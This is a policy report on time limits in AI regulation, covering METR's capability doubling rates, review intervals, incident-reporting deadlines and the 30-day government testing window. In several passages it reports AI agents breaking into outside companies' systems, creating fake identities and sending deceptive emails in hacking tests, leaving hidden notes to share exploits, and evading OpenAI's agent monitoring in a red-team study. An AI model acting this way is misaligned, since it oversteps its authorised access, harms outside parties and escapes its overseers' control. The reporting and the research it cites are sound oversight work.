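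At the middle rate, if the model at one yearly review manages tasks that take a person one hour, its successor at the next would manage seven-hour tasks. At the fastest rate, the successor would manage 48-hour tasks, which is more than a working week. The 48-hour figure depends heavily on the exact doubling time. With a doubling time of 2.5 months instead of 2.15, it would fall to 28 hours. At either doubling time, a year is long enough for a model to go from helping with part of someone's job to doing several days of it alone.

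Reviewing at least once per doubling would require a review every four months at the middle rate and about every two months at the fastest. The states' three-month summaries are frequent enough for the middle rate but not quite for the fastest, and the yearly framework reviews are too infrequent for either.

### What do these rates leave out?

Unlike much real work, the tasks in METR's measure have clear goals and a way of checking the result. A model may finish a seven-hour programming exercise but fail at a one-hour job that requires persuading a colleague or guessing what a customer meant. A success rate of 50% is also much too low for many uses, though perhaps not for an attacker who can try again.

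Task length is also a poor measure of safeguards. If a company makes its model twice as capable and ten times harder to misuse, the model may have become safer overall. A small gain in ability can also matter a great deal, for example if it lets a model complete the last step of an attack that it could previously only start.

METR's November estimate covers one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. That help could make progress faster still, but progress could also slow down if something else, such as chip supply, becomes the bottleneck.

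The most serious objection to using the table on safety frameworks is that a plan doesn't go out of date in proportion to the improvement in the models it covers. Suppose a framework requires stronger security for any model that can break into a network by itself. That requirement works equally well whether a model reaches that level in two months or two years, provided that someone tests for it. The framework fails when models become dangerous in a way its authors didn't foresee, or when its safeguards stop working. A sevenfold increase in ability creates more opportunities for both, but nobody has measured how many.

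Test results become outdated sooner than plans do. A test result describes a particular model with particular tools, and a few months later people may be using the same model with better tools, or a newer model. A yearly review of the framework is therefore easier to defend than yearly testing would be.

### Texts that already adjust

Under the Code, signatories must reassess their framework every 12 months or when they have reasonable grounds to think that it no longer works, "whichever is sooner". Such grounds include a serious incident involving a similar model from another company, weaker safeguards, and a planned change in how the company develops models. The assessment must also consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the following 12 months, evidently because a yearly review would otherwise describe only the previous year.

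Signatories choose trigger points at which they will run quick evaluations of their models. The Code suggests basing these on measures such as elapsed time, the computing used in training, the stage of development or the number of people with access. A computing trigger, like a trading halt set off by a fall in share prices, comes sooner when the activity speeds up. If a company tests after every fourfold increase in computing, and its computing doubles every four months, it tests every eight months. If the doubling time falls to two months, it tests every four months.

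The most capable models on the market also need an updated safety report every six months. A signatory can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model, or if a more capable one will replace it on the market in less than a month. If the signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the old safety case, it has to finish the new report before releasing the change. Because this deadline is tied to the release instead of a set number of days, it can't become too long as AI development speeds up.

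Other updates are due within "a reasonable amount of time". This deadline also adjusts to the pace of AI development, but companies and the AI Office may disagree for months about what is reasonable.

The state laws themselves set no such trigger for the yearly review. A developer must, however, describe in its framework what will make it update the framework, and must then follow what it wrote. A company that promises a review after every serious incident must therefore carry one out, but a company can also promise much less. New York does use the "whichever occurs earlier" formula for a form giving a developer's owners, addresses and contact details. The developer must renew the form every two years, when ownership of the model changes, or when any of the information changes materially. A change of contact details may therefore require a prompt update, while a newly discovered danger might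 wait for the annual review.

The flexible schedule for internal risk summaries can also be made shorter or longer. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, a developer could replace three months with one month or six, as long as the new schedule is reasonable and the developer informs the state in writing. California's agreement isn't needed, but New York and Illinois require the state to agree, which gives their officials a chance to ask for a faster schedule when internal use becomes riskier. They get that chance only if a developer proposes a change, so a developer can keep the three-month schedule by not proposing one.

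These summaries are also limited to "any assessment" that a developer has made, so a developer that has made none since the last summary may have nothing to send. This matters because a company can use a new model in its own research for months before releasing it, and the duty to publish a report applies only at release.

From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer in the state's law. The required recommendations don't cover the law's time limits, although these are just as likely to become outdated. New York and Illinois ask their agencies for yearly recommendations on the whole law, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively.

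### What companies have promised

AI companies tried evaluation intervals before any of these laws existed. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for tests of dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in *effective compute* (training computation adjusted for better methods). It also called for tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed for tests after a sixfold increase or three months of progress in fine-tuning.

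In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six. It said the shorter schedule had pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of more thorough tests and better methods. Some suspicion is reasonable because the company was justifying the relaxation of its own rule. But the explanation is plausible, since researchers who must produce a full set of results every three months have little time left to invent harder tests.

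Later policies relied less on such numbers. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 dropped the twofold trigger and tied evaluations to new models and significant changes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 calls for a published risk report every three to six months. If task length doubled every 2.15 months, it would grow 2.6-fold in three months and almost sevenfold in six.

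Google DeepMind's 2025 policies use an *alert threshold*, a test result low enough to give warning before a model could become dangerous. The longer the interval between tests, the lower the threshold has to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 70-hour tasks, and that task length doubles every 4.3 months. The threshold would have to be about 10 hours with yearly tests and about 43 hours with tests every three months. A company that tests rarely can still be safe if it takes precautions early, though with yearly tests it may take them up to a year before they're needed. If progress speeds up, the company has to lower the threshold or test more often.

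A stage-based review, like OpenAI's, has the advantage that nobody can reach the next stage without one. It works less well for a model that stays at the same stage while people keep improving its tools, which is the reason Anthropic gave for using a calendar interval. The Code requires parts of both approaches, and its signatories can't drop them by publishing a new policy, although they could withdraw from the Code.

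### Why did the EU postpone its high-risk rules?

The EU has given companies that sell high-risk AI systems much more time than any of these intervals. Most of their duties were to start on August 2, 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force six days before that date. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, is now December 2, 2027. The deadline for those built into products such as toys and medical devices is August 2, 2028, a year later than before.

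The main reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards, according to Cooley. The Act sets broad requirements, such as accuracy and robustness, and the standards bodies that were supposed to translate these into specific tests hadn't finished. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* adds that the delay was meant to ensure that companies had the standards and guidelines before the requirements began. After consultations, the European Commission had concluded that problems like this shortage could jeopardise the start of key provisions.

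The Commission had contributed to the shortage. It had until August 2, 2025 to give companies guidance on reporting serious incidents, but published only a draft, on September 26, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (2025). It also missed a deadline of February 2, 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines* attributes that delay to the proposed amendment, which makes some sense, since the Commission was trying to change the timetable the guidelines were meant to support. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, written after the amendment, still lists both documents as drafts.

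CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the Commission originally proposed starting the duties six months after it confirmed that standards or other suitable guidance were available, or twelve months after for systems built into products. The dates in December 2027 and August 2028 were the latest the duties could start. The European Parliament and the member governments made those dates the only ones in the text they adopted in June 2026, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

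If the standards are ready by February 1, 2027, the duties for hiring software would have started on August 1 under the proposal. Under the adopted text, job applicants have to wait four months longer for those duties to apply. If the standards are late, the duties start on the same date under both versions. But the adopted text lets companies know the date well in advance, and nobody can delay or hurry the start by arguing about whether a standard is good enough.

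If the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubles every 4.3 months, it would grow about 13-fold in sixteen months. That growth doesn't measure the risk of every regulated product, because software that ranks job applicants doesn't become 13 times more dangerous when models get better at programming. But the software may become a different kind of product, such as an agent that interviews and rejects applicants by itself. The standards bodies will then have spent the extra time on tests for the earlier product.

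The delay also covers the reporting limits in Article 73, so an employer's software could do serious harm in 2026 without triggering the 15-day reporting limit. The Code's separate limits for the most powerful models were not postponed, which is fortunate because the case for speed is stronger there.

### Faster reports or better ones?

The argument that 15 days is too slow is that the same harm can spread quickly. If a model helps one person break into a power company, thousands of other people may be able to ask it for the same help that afternoon, and a competitor's model may have the same weakness. CISA gives federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous software flaws. California's law would let a developer wait 15 days to report that its model had used such a flaw in a catastrophic attack.

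California's 24-hour rule covers only part of this problem, because it applies only to imminent risks of death or serious physical injury. If an AI agent stole a billion dollars from banks and could do it again, the 15-day limit would apply. The Code's shorter limits for infrastructure and security breaches make more sense here, because they depend on how the harm is likely to spread.

A fast report helps only if somebody acts on it. Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. In all three American states, officials must review the reports and may pass them on, but they have no deadline. A developer in New York could rush to report within 72 hours, and the report could wait weeks until someone able to understand it had time to read it.

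The states should receive few reports, because few companies train frontier models and the definition of an incident is so narrow that a year might pass without one. They are shorter of expertise, since an official who has never worked on such a model may struggle to tell a serious deception from a harmless bug. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running the law, which should help their offices hire people. In the EU, high-risk systems are far more numerous, and if indirect links count, an authority could receive dozens of reports a week, each with its own seven-day limit. It could then develop the same kind of backlog as a records office.

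Authorities also need companies to report incidents by the same standard. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act (2024)* identifies the difficulty of judging consistently which incidents are serious enough to report. If one company reports every wrong diagnosis and another reports only those that lead to a lawsuit, the more careful company will look more dangerous. A shorter deadline would not fix this, and might make it worse by leaving companies less time to check each incident.

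The states require a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. Under the codified California section, as published by Counsel Stack, a developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to. Because the first report may be the only one the state gets, a 15-day report could be better than a 72-hour one.

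The Code removes most of this conflict between speed and quality by asking for several reports. The first is due within days, with a note of what the developer doesn't yet know. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analyzing the causes is due within 60 days after that. If California also required follow-up reports, it could shorten its first limit to 72 hours with little extra work for the developers concerned, since they will have to meet that limit in New York anyway.

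Penalties are a weaker reason to expect punctual reports. In New York, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. For the smallest company in that category, the maximum fine is 0.2% of its $500 million annual revenue. A company worried about its reputation might prefer the fine, although hiding the incident would probably cost it much more if the incident later became public.

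California is due to publish its first anonymised summary of reported incidents on January 1, 2027. Each report must include the date of the incident, so the state could calculate the number of days between each incident and its report. If there are enough incidents, this would show whether most of the delay comes from the 15-day reporting period or from the time taken to discover the incident.

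## How long should a government have to test a model before release?

A government can find dangerous abilities sooner by testing a model before release than by waiting for incident reports, but every day of testing may delay the product. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which AI developers may choose to let US officials test their most capable models for up to 30 days. An unsigned draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some companies wanted about 14. Neither the order nor the draft includes a reason for its limit.

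### From 90 days to 30

The order was a response to AI models that are good at hacking. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, which it said could exploit software flaws at an unprecedented pace, and gave access only to a limited group of organisations. The White House then negotiated with AI companies over how early officials should see such models. In *White House postpones executive order on AI*, Gold and Holmes reported for CNN that some companies preferred a period shorter than 90 days, "such as 14 days". Gold and Holmes don't name the companies, and 14 days was only an example, so the report is weak evidence of what the whole industry wanted.

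Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand, saying the draft "gets in the way" of America's lead over China. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser and former White House AI czar, had told Trump that voluntary testing could become a licensing system in practice and slow releases.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing both the 30-day period and the voluntary framework, while others pushed for compulsory testing. But the May draft, published in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, was already voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing in the same words as the final order. Only the number of days changed significantly, as LaCasse, a writer for the privacy association IAPP, also concluded. The 30-day period, like the EU's 72-hour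 deadline for reporting data breaches, seems to be the result of bargaining.

### Which models, and 30 days before what?

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency consults other officials and then decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of the models' hacking abilities. A model exceptionally good at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would apparently not qualify. The threshold is also classified, but officials can share it with developers, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

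The access period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together. These partners get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. Press reports such as Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* describe the 30 days as ending at public release, which can be much later. If a company plans to give its model to selected banks on September 1 and to everyone on October 1, the government's 30 days run from August 2 to September 1, and the public gets the model 60 days after testing began. The order doesn't specify how much time should pass between the partner release and the public release.

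A developer can also offer officials five days, or none, so the order creates no waiting period for the company. For the government, the 30 days work like a response deadline, and by default the company goes ahead.

### The unpublished framework and the accord

In August the White House finished the detailed framework for these tests but kept it private. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments. People who attended briefings described some of its contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework keeps the 30-day period. It covers only closed models, which outsiders can't download, that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define which abilities or risks qualify.

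Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes the test results more likely to hold for the product people will use. But if testers find a problem on day 25 that requires retraining, the company has to postpone the launch or release the model with the problem. Testing an earlier version would leave more time for repairs, though someone would also have to check the final version.

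On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate, voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. There are no penalties for missing a deadline (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

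The accord covers companies' own checks, so the government's access period appears to be unchanged. The auditors could still make the 30 days more useful, because an auditor who already knows a company's systems could start long before the government does, and officials could begin with the auditor's results.

### What has to happen in that time?

Testers first need secure access to the model. The August framework reportedly requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model. Mistakes in the setup can be serious. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) describes a test in which the testing company Irregular accidentally gave one of Meta's models internet access. The model then broke into another company's systems.

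No evaluator seems to have published how many days a secure setup takes, but experience should shorten it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested models since the Biden administration. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) points out that the order doesn't mention CAISI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thinks the new assessments may build on CAISI's work. If the NSA and its partners have to start from scratch, they will lose days that CAISI could have saved.

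AI can probably speed up the tests themselves the most, because testers can run many copies of a model at once and use software to score the answers. But a single copy can take days to finish a difficult task. Mythos needed 60 hours to find its attack on the digital signature method HAWK, and a tester who stopped it after 24 hours might have concluded that it couldn't find one.

Interpreting the results is harder to speed up. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by two models against real people and organisations during hacking tests. The actions included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, so ordinary users might never see this behaviour. Nolan reports that in early August researchers still didn't fully understand why the models had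 moved from the test environment to real targets.

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) gives one of the few published figures for how long such testing takes. Two researchers, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. They had deep access and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. Testing this one part of one company's safeguards would have used 70% of the government's 30 days. The report came out on October 22 and describes the system as of July 21, three months earlier. Some of that time probably went into preparing a public version, which officials wouldn't need if they only wanted a confidential answer.

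After that, the company and the government have to agree on what to fix, and the testers should check that the fix works. Officials may also use the model to search for flaws in their own software, and those flaws then need patches. The order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate this work.

The following schedule shows how the tasks compete for the 30 days. The numbers are invented.

| Task | Days without AI help | Days with AI help |
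|---|---|---|
| Set up secure access | 4 | 4 |
| Run the tests | 8 | 1 |
| Interpret the results | 8 | 6 |
| Agree on fixes and test again | 7 | 6 |
| Left for patching other systems | 3 | 13 |

In this example, making the tests eight times faster saves only seven days. A 14-day period would be too short even with AI help, because the first four tasks would still take 17 days. A 90-day period would leave 63 days for patching without AI help and 73 with it.

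### Does a longer period mean more testing?

Companies now release models so often that tests of successive models can overlap. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and had released a newer model, Fable, by late June. A 90-day test of Mythos that began on the day of the announcement would still have been running when Fable came out. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June, then GPT-6, then GPT-6.2 in November, so the average gap between its releases was at most about eleven weeks.

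The average number of models under test at once is:

models under test = companies × test period ÷ time between releases

If six companies each submit a model every 60 days, officials will be testing three models at a time with a 30-day period and nine with a 90-day period. Suppose they have 30 testers, all fully occupied and taking no days off. Each model then gets 300 working days of testing under either period, from ten testers over 30 days or from between three and four testers over 90 days.

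Tripling the testing period adds no testing unless the government also hires more testers or already has idle ones. A longer period does help with steps that involve waiting, such as a company retraining its model or a hospital installing a patch. If the problem is too little testing, hiring more testers is the better remedy.

### The case for more time

The best reason for a long testing period is that it allows time to patch software. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Engadget there was "a lot of sense" in letting infrastructure providers find and patch flaws before powerful hacking abilities become widely available.

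Officials might use a new model to find a serious flaw on day 10, with a patch ready the same day. If organisations take a median of 43 days to install it, as Verizon found for known exploited flaws, half will have done so by day 53. Releasing the model to the public on day 30 would give attackers 23 days to use it before then, whereas a release on day 90 would come 37 days after that point.

However, the trusted-partner stage can provide the same protection. If the government has the model for 30 days and the partner stage then lasts 23, the public gets it on day 53. This stage also includes the people who have to do the repairs. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced early access for another 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). For hospitals and banks, the length of the partner stage may matter more than whether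 the NSA gets 30 or 90 days.

Defenders also lose their head start when anyone else releases a model with similar abilities. The framework excludes open models, and Nolan describes those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. If an open model with the same hacking skills appeared on day 40, a 90-day period would give defenders only 40 days.

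### What does a delay cost?

Sacks and Trump argued that long reviews would hurt American companies in the race with China. A company can still release as many models, because its engineers can work on the next one during the review. But customers get each model later, and a fixed delay puts them further behind as development speeds up. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.3 months, it grows about 1.2-fold in 30 days and 1.6-fold in 90. If it doubles every 2.15 months, it grows about 1.4-fold and 2.6-fold over the same periods.

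If a company is three months ahead of its closest foreign rival and the rival faces no delay, a 30-day delay would cut the company's lead in released products to two months, and a 90-day delay would eliminate it. The company would still have the better model internally, which matters if the race is about research or military use.

A long American test could also delay tests elsewhere. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites one source who said companies might not be able to share a model with allied governments during the 90 days. If Britain had to wait until the Americans finished, its own tests would add to the delay. Letting both governments test at the same time would avoid this, if the framework allows it.

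A short test period doesn't guarantee a short delay, because the government can restrict access in ways that don't depend on the 30 days. Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and to let officials approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The Center for American Progress reports that the government also used export controls to force Fable and Mythos out of public access.

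The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, not even the administration. A company under such a system can't tell whether it will wait five days or five months. It might prefer a 60-day test with published criteria to a 30-day test followed by negotiations with no time limit.

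### Risks before release

Tying the test to release also misses harm that a model can do while only its developer is using it. OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an incident involving an unreleased model. Nolan reports that OpenAI researchers traced the incident back to early May. By their account, agents had struggled with security tasks during tests of the model and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. They later used the notes to share partial exploits and divide up the work.

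If a company starts using a model internally in January and plans to release it in June, a government with a 30-day testing period may first see it in May. Extending the period to 90 days would move that to March, still two months after internal use began. Three states require regular summaries of internal risk assessments, which could reveal a problem sooner, but only if the developer has assessed the model.

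The August framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the test, and Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the company could use the model freely for months but would have to restrict its use for 30 days just before launch. That could help prevent theft or tampering during the test, but not in the earlier months.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has proposed a time limit that would start much earlier. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) summarises the plan, which Axios first reported. A developer would have to pause for 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei also wants compulsory risk assessments and independent audits, with evaluators working inside the companies. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning it would let established companies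 shape the rules to their own advantage.

Unlike the 30 days in the order, Amodei's pause would be a true waiting period, and it could slow development considerably. If each model takes 60 days to build with its predecessor's help, the pause would lengthen the cycle to between 120 and 150 days. The real slowdown would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the older model during the pause. Sacks's objection has some merit, since a large company can wait more easily than a start-up. Exempting developers far behind the frontier would address much of this objection.

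### How quickly does an assessment age?

Even a thorough assessment of internal risk may be out of date by the time anyone outside the company has checked it. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20, between 81 and 111 days later, depending on the day in July.

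METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training that makes models behave well. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

This reasoning soon goes out of date because the models keep getting more capable. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.3 months, it would have grown 1.5- to 1.8-fold while METR's review was under way or awaiting publication. If it doubles every 2.15 months, it would have grown 2.4- to 3.2-fold. Neither figure shows that the risk had become high by October, but an argument that a model is too weak to do much damage needs checking again whenever the company starts using a stronger one.

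Release test results go out of date more slowly than an assessment of the risk inside a company, if the developer doesn't change the model during testing. Results from day 10 of a 90-day period would be 80 days old at release, but they would still describe the same model. An assessment of internal risk has to cover whatever staff are currently using, which may be a model that didn't exist when the assessment began.

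## How can a time limit be written to adjust?

Executive Order 14409 lets officials test a model for up to 30 days, and that limit will stay the same even if testing becomes ten times faster. Drafters have at least eight ways to write a limit that can change with the regulated activity. Lawmakers and regulators already use most of them, and one clause can combine several.

### Calculate it from a measured process time

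The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that governments aren't secretly using nuclear material for weapons. It bases its timetable on the *conversion time*, which is how long a government would need to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency also has *detection goals*, the longest time that should pass before inspectors notice that a large amount is missing. Inspectors have to visit more often when the goal is shorter.

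The conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary. The goals are as quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005).

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Other unused forms of these materials, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
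| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The estimates assume that the state already has the factories, has tested its methods and has built the rest of the bomb. The IAEA may set longer goals for a country where it has found no sign of undeclared material.

These goals have a stated basis, unlike the 72-hour limit for reporting data breaches. If a new technique cut the conversion time for used fuel from months to weeks, anyone could see that the goal for used fuel had become too long.

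Even so, the agency did not follow its own estimates closely. Cochran finds the estimate of 7–10 days reasonable, since American scientists made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But the goal for that material is a month, three to four times as long. An advisory group proposed the goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines. Actual inspections were less frequent than the goals called for, because the agency was short of resources and member countries resisted.

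A drafter can make this kind of drift harder by writing the formula into the rule, for example by requiring detection within half the conversion time. An agency that couldn't afford enough inspections would then have to admit that it was missing the limit. Setting the limit at half the conversion time would also address another of Cochran's complaints, that even prompt detection leaves too little time for diplomacy. Inspectors who discover a theft on the day the bomb parts are finished have met a limit equal to the conversion time, but too late for anyone to do much about the theft.

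### Use a trigger with a latest date

A duty can start when something happens, with a date as a backstop:

start = the earlier of (trigger + preparation time) and the latest date

Trading pauses show that a trigger can work well when it is a number everyone can see. The EU's Code of Practice combines triggers with yearly reviews. The European Commission also wanted a trigger for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that companies had the standards they needed.

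Businesses disagreed about the idea, and lawmakers chose fixed dates in the end. A European Parliament briefing from March 2026 reports that SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the dates to depend on the standards. Two telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, preferred fixed dates, and so did Denmark, which praised "definitive deadlines" in its comments on a compromise text.

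The main objection, raised in CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, was that businesses would have had no firm date to plan for. The choice of trigger made this worse. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that publishing standards would not have been enough, because the Commission also had to decide that they gave companies adequate support. Companies would have had to guess when it would make that decision.

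A better trigger would be an event that anyone can check, such as the publication of a named standard, but the duties would then start even if the standard turned out to be useless. Companies also need time to prepare. Denmark wanted official guidance to be available at least six months before the duties applied, which would have given companies about as much notice under a fixed date as under the trigger.

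### Set tiers by observable risk

CISA's directive on software flaws sets time limits of three days or more, depending on the answers to four questions. The IAEA's goals also vary by type of material.

Tiers can adjust without anyone rewriting the time limits. If AI makes more attacks automatable, more flaws will meet that condition and move to a shorter limit. But the urgent tier may then grow too large. An agency that can fix ten flaws in three days will miss the deadline if AI moves a hundred into that tier, and its staff may neglect the worst ones while trying to fix them all. CISA would then need to add a condition or rank the flaws within the tier.

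A tier also depends on information that may be missing or wrong. If a company classifies its own incidents, it has a reason to call a serious one minor. The best protection is to assume the worst until somebody shows otherwise, so that nobody can gain time by leaving a question unanswered. The IAEA assumes in its standard inspection criteria that any state might have the means to convert diverted material, and FedRAMP assumes in its rules that attackers can automate an exploit.

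### Let a regulator amend the number

The EU's treaties allow a law to let the Commission change that law's "non-essential" parts through *delegated acts*, which don't need the full legislative procedure. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can use delegated acts to change this threshold as hardware and training methods improve. The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and can extend that by another three.

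California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the bill's computing threshold from 2027, but a model would still have had to cost more than $100 million to train, adjusted for inflation, for the law to cover it. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O’Keefe and Frazier, 2026) describes this arrangement in a footnote. The agency could have kept up with technical progress without extending the law to cheap models made by small companies.

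Regulators often leave such powers unused. The SEC could have proposed an exception shorter than one second at any time after 2005 but never adopted one. A regulator has to defend any change against companies that dislike it, and few people notice when a limit stays the same. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring the regulator to publish a decision with reasons every year, even if it changes nothing.

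Other bodies may also have a veto. The IAEA's board can add a material to the list that inspectors watch, but under the standard agreement the addition binds a state only once that state accepts it.

### Replace the number with a standard

A law can require a report "without undue delay" and leave regulators and courts to decide what that means. Lawyers call such open wording a *standard*, and a fixed limit such as 15 days a *rule*. The SEC used a standard when it required exchanges to respond "immediately".

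Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs. A rule usually costs more to write, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. A standard costs more to use, because each company has to guess what it requires and each judge has to decide afterwards. A rule is therefore cheaper overall if:

number of cases > extra cost of writing the rule ÷ extra cost of applying the standard to each case

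As a hypothetical example, a rule might cost $1 million to write and $1,000 to apply to each case, while a standard might cost $100,000 to write and $10,000 to apply. The rule would be cheaper overall after 100 cases. But if the activity keeps speeding up and lawmakers have to write the rule three times, it would be cheaper only after about 320 cases.

By this reasoning, a fixed time limit makes sense for American records requests, which number over a million a year. A standard is more attractive for incidents that frontier AI developers must report, because there may be only a handful of them and the right limit could change every few months.

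Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to do what the law requires if they can easily find out what that is. The main weakness of a standard is that it makes this hard. An engineer who discovers an incident on a Friday night needs to know whether Monday is soon enough, and a court ruling two years later won't help. A cautious company may report too early, with half the facts, while a bolder one may wait three weeks and rely on a good lawyer to defend the delay.

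Many laws combine a flexible standard with a fixed limit. The GDPR requires companies to report a data breach "without undue delay" and, where feasible, within 72 hours. As investigations get faster, "undue delay" can come to mean a shorter time, while the 72-hour limit marks when a report is clearly late. Companies may still treat the 72 hours as the time they are allowed, though.

### Require a review or an expiry date

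Lawmakers can also order a later review of a limit because it may go out of date. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched for American programmes that commit in advance to reconsider a rule and also gather new evidence for that review. They call this *planned adaptation*. Only five of the 32 initiatives they examined qualified. Six others were promises to review existing rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any agency had kept them.

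The most developed of the five programmes covers air pollution. Since 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency has had to review its health standards for six pollutants every five years. It has repeatedly missed that schedule, and it began several reviews only after people sued.

The late reviews were still useful. The early standard for airborne particles targeted visible black smoke. When studies showed that smaller particles were more closely linked to illness, the agency switched to limiting particles under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5. If Congress had only told it to adjust the old number, the agency might have spent decades refining a limit on the wrong particles. Reviewers of a reporting deadline should likewise check whether the time runs from the right event.

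Agencies had understandable reasons to resist reviews. Officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the money to write new rules. Changing a rule can also look like weakness, and it is awkward to punish a company for breaking a rule that may soon be relaxed. The researchers suspect that companies often prefer a bad rule that stays the same to one that keeps changing. Congress had to impose the air quality reviews.

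All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s in 1974, Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board independent of the Transportation Department, whose aviation agency certifies aircraft. The board investigates after every civil aviation accident instead of waiting for a scheduled review. Authorities have adopted over 80% of its more than 10,000 recommendations.

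A time limit can become obsolete because public expectations change, as well as because the regulated activity speeds up. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), a conference report that starts from the pacing problem, includes changes in social values and opinions among the reasons to adapt. For example, the public may come to expect faster warnings even if the technology hasn't changed.

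The review interval can itself become too long. Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, proposes a formula for companies that need to keep up with changing regulations:

review interval ≈ constant ÷ (rate of change × importance × dependency × uncertainty)

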